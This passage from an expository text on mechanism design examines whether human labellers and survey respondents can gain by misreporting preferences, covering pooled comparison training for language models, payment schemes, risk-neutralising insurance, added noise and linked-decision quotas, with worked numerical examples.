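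Even where the assumption holds, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can move the median. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The comparisons must also cover everything the system might do, not just its best behaviour. The total reward approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, but part of the bound on the shortfall is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each makes. Doubling the number of labellers therefore takes four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant. The other part depends on the median weight being close to the average, which may not be true if a few people feel strongly and most feel mildly the other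 way.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the ordinary method, in which the developer pools all comparisons without recording who made them. They consider a model that chooses between two outputs, picking each with the probability it has learned. On average, the model affects every person's welfare as if it drew a random labeller for each choice and followed that labeller's preference. Each labeller therefore does best by answering honestly, provided that labellers make no random errors and the model faces the same mixture of choices in use as in training.

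The two results differ because pooling gives a labeller only one vote on each comparison, while a method that estimates each labeller's weights and adds them up lets her exaggerate how much she cares. The result also depends on what the developer does after training. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Siththaranjan and others showing that standard training in effect ranks outputs by the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. If the system always gives the highest-ranked output, labellers could again benefit from lying.

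Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a majority vote on each separate choice is strategyproof too. If the choices were between pairs of gambles, the votes would reveal something about people's risk attitudes, as long as the system used each vote only to decide between the two gambles in that pair. If it combined the votes into a utility curve and used the curve to make other choices, people could again gain by lying.

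In the worst case, a random dictatorship may achieve almost none of the possible welfare, for instance when most people have a weak preference and a few have a very strong one the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model answers. In these four cases, the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare. Under both the random dictatorship and the method that maximised total welfare, some people ended up worse off than with a model that chose at random. These calculations treat the recorded choices as sincere, so they measure the welfare lost by using a strategyproof rule, not how much people lie without one.

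### Payment against influence

An interviewer can also pay people for honest answers and hope that the payment outweighs their wish to influence the system. Suppose the system averages the reports of N people, each between 0 and 1, so a lie of size d moves the average by d/N. Let K be the value to Ana, in pounds, of moving the average by a full point in her direction. Her lie then gains her Kd/N. If the interviewer uses the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure with prizes that are s pounds apart, the lie costs her about sd²/2, because the penalty grows with the square of the lie. For small sums, we can ignore her risk aversion:

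net gain = Kd/N − sd²/2

best lie = K/(Ns)

| People (N) | Value of a full point (K) | Prize (s) | Best lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1,000 | £20 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | £1,000 | £20 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | £100,000 | £20 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | £1 million | £20 | the largest possible |
| 1 million | £1 million | £20 | 0.05 |

With 10,000 people and a K of £1,000, Ana's best lie is too small to matter and gains her less than a tenth of a penny. With a K of £1 million, the formula gives 5, which is beyond the end of the scale, so she reports 0 or 1. Small payments can therefore protect a survey about minor matters, but not one about pensions or health.

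To keep the best lie at d, the prizes must total Ns = K/d, however many people share them. If K is £1 million and the designer will tolerate a lie of 0.05, the total is £20 million, which could be £2,000 for each of 10,000 people or £20 for each of a million.

The model is optimistic in several ways, one of which is that it assumes the system responds smoothly to the average report, as few systems do. Suppose instead that the system switches policy when the average passes ½, that the switch is worth K to Ana, and that each of the 10,000 others is equally likely to report any number from 0 to 1. Her lie then changes the policy with a probability of about 0.014d, which is about 140 times d/N. With a K of only £1,000, her best lie rises from 0.005 to about 0.7, or as far as the scale allows if that is less. If the average were very unlikely to fall near ½, her influence would be almost zero.

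K may also grow with the size of the group, because people care about one another. If Ana believes that a full point in her direction would be worth £1 to each of the others, and values their gains as much as her own, her best lie is at least 0.05 in a group of any size. Coordination also makes lies larger. If 100 members agree to lie for their common benefit, each one's best lie is 100 times larger, so 0.5 instead of 0.005.

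A lie can also hurt people through their own decisions, as it did when Maya's report governed her own gambles as well as her assistant's negotiations. In 2020 Arnaud Fickinger, Stuart Russell and colleagues applied this idea to what they called multi-principal assistance games, in which a robot helps several people while it learns what they want. In one version, people first work for themselves, which earns them rewards and shows the robot their preferences. The robot then acts to maximise everyone's total reward. If people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work, they do best to work towards what they really want, because they would lose too much by pretending. In the model, if Ana's report also governed 50 of her own £20 choices, her best lie would fall from the largest possible to 0.1 when K is £1 million.

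### Mechanisms that do not ask about risk

Hylland's theorem applies to rules without payments. If people can state what each policy is worth to them in pounds, the system doesn't need to ask them about gambles. It can choose the policy with the highest total value and charge each person for the harm her report does to the others. Suppose a utility of 1 in the pension example is worth £100. If Ana reports £0 for Middle, Cautious wins instead, and the chosen policy's value to Ben and Carla together falls from £170 to £80. She pays £90 for a change worth £40 to her, so she is better off telling the truth.

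Risk attitudes matter again when the rule itself uses chance, because a cautious person may then lie to avoid a bad draw. Dughmi and Peres (2018), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, remove this motive by insuring everyone. They start from any rule that is truthful for risk-neutral people, and replace each person's payment with:

new payment = reported value of the outcome − expected payoff according to the report

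Here "payoff" means the value of the outcome minus the original payment. Suppose the system draws one member at random and follows her. Cautious, Middle and Bold are worth £100, £60 and £0 to Ana, or £53.33 on average. Under the new scheme, Ana pays £46.67 if Cautious wins, pays £6.67 if Middle wins, and receives £53.33 if Bold wins, so she ends up £53.33 better off whichever policy wins.

If she claims that Cautious is worth £200, the average of her reported values rises to £86.67. She then pays £113.33 if Cautious wins, which leaves her £13.33 worse off, and ends up with £86.67 if either of the others wins. Her average outcome is still £53.33, but it now carries risk. Anyone with a concave utility function prefers the certain £53.33 from reporting truthfully, so the designer doesn't need to know her ρ. The scheme also works for Omar, who is pessimistic about odds, because he values every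 gamble at less than its average.

But someone who enjoys risk could lie to create a gamble. Payments also have to flow in both directions, and for some complicated rules nobody can calculate the expected payoffs exactly. Dughmi and Peres acknowledge these limits and note that a designer who had not assumed risk neutrality might have chosen a different rule. Somebody also has to bear the risk that the members give up. A large company could insure thousands of small, unrelated gambles, but a market crash would hit every member of the pension scheme at once. A total in pounds also gives more weight to the wishes of people who have more money to spend.

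Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, also cover risk seekers, by adding risk instead of removing it. They prove that if one gamble has a higher average payoff than another, adding a suitable independent random sum to both makes the one with the higher average more attractive to everyone who prefers more money to less. A designer can therefore start with a rule under which honesty has the highest average payoff and add such a random sum to each person's payment. Honesty is then best for people with almost any utility function, provided that the others are honest.

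The random sums are too large for most practical uses. Pomatto and colleagues use a random sum with a standard deviation of $3,525 to make everyone accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. The sum can't have an upper or lower limit, and extreme values must be more common than under a normal distribution. Risk-averse people would want compensation for taking part.

### Linked decisions

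In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed linking many decisions together to restrain exaggeration without payments. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about 100 separate investments. For each investment, each of them has an even chance of caring a lot, in which case getting their way is worth 3, or a little, in which case it is worth 1. If the system treats the decisions separately, both always claim to care a lot, so the system has to toss a coin and the average gain per decision is 2. If it knew who cared more, the average would be 2.5.

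Now suppose each of them must claim to care a lot exactly 50 times, and the system tosses a coin when their claims are equal. If Ben's claims are strong half the time, a strong claim raises Ana's chance of getting her way from 25% to 75%. If she moves a strong claim from an investment worth 3 to one worth 1, she loses ½ × 3 and gains ½ × 1, so she does best to make strong claims where she cares most. She may care a lot about 45 or 55 investments and have to make five false claims, but the share of claims that are false shrinks as the number of decisions grows.

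Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm tested this idea on people in an experiment published in 2012. Pairs of subjects voted on two options, and each subject privately knew whether their own preference was weak or strong. When the decisions were separate and partners changed, subjects overwhelmingly claimed to have strong preferences. A quota of the kind Jackson and Sonnenschein proposed achieved nearly all the possible gains. The experiment is good evidence that people exaggerate to steer a joint decision and that a quota restrains them. But the experimenters assigned the preferences, so subjects knew exactly how much each option was worth to them, whereas people asked about their own risk attitudes often don't know this.

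Quotas also rely on preferences varying from one decision to the next in a known pattern, but a risk attitude is more like a lasting trait. Ana may be cautious about nearly every investment, and a rule that let her say so only half the time would force her to lie about the rest. The system could set her quota from her earlier reports, but then she would have a reason to exaggerate those.
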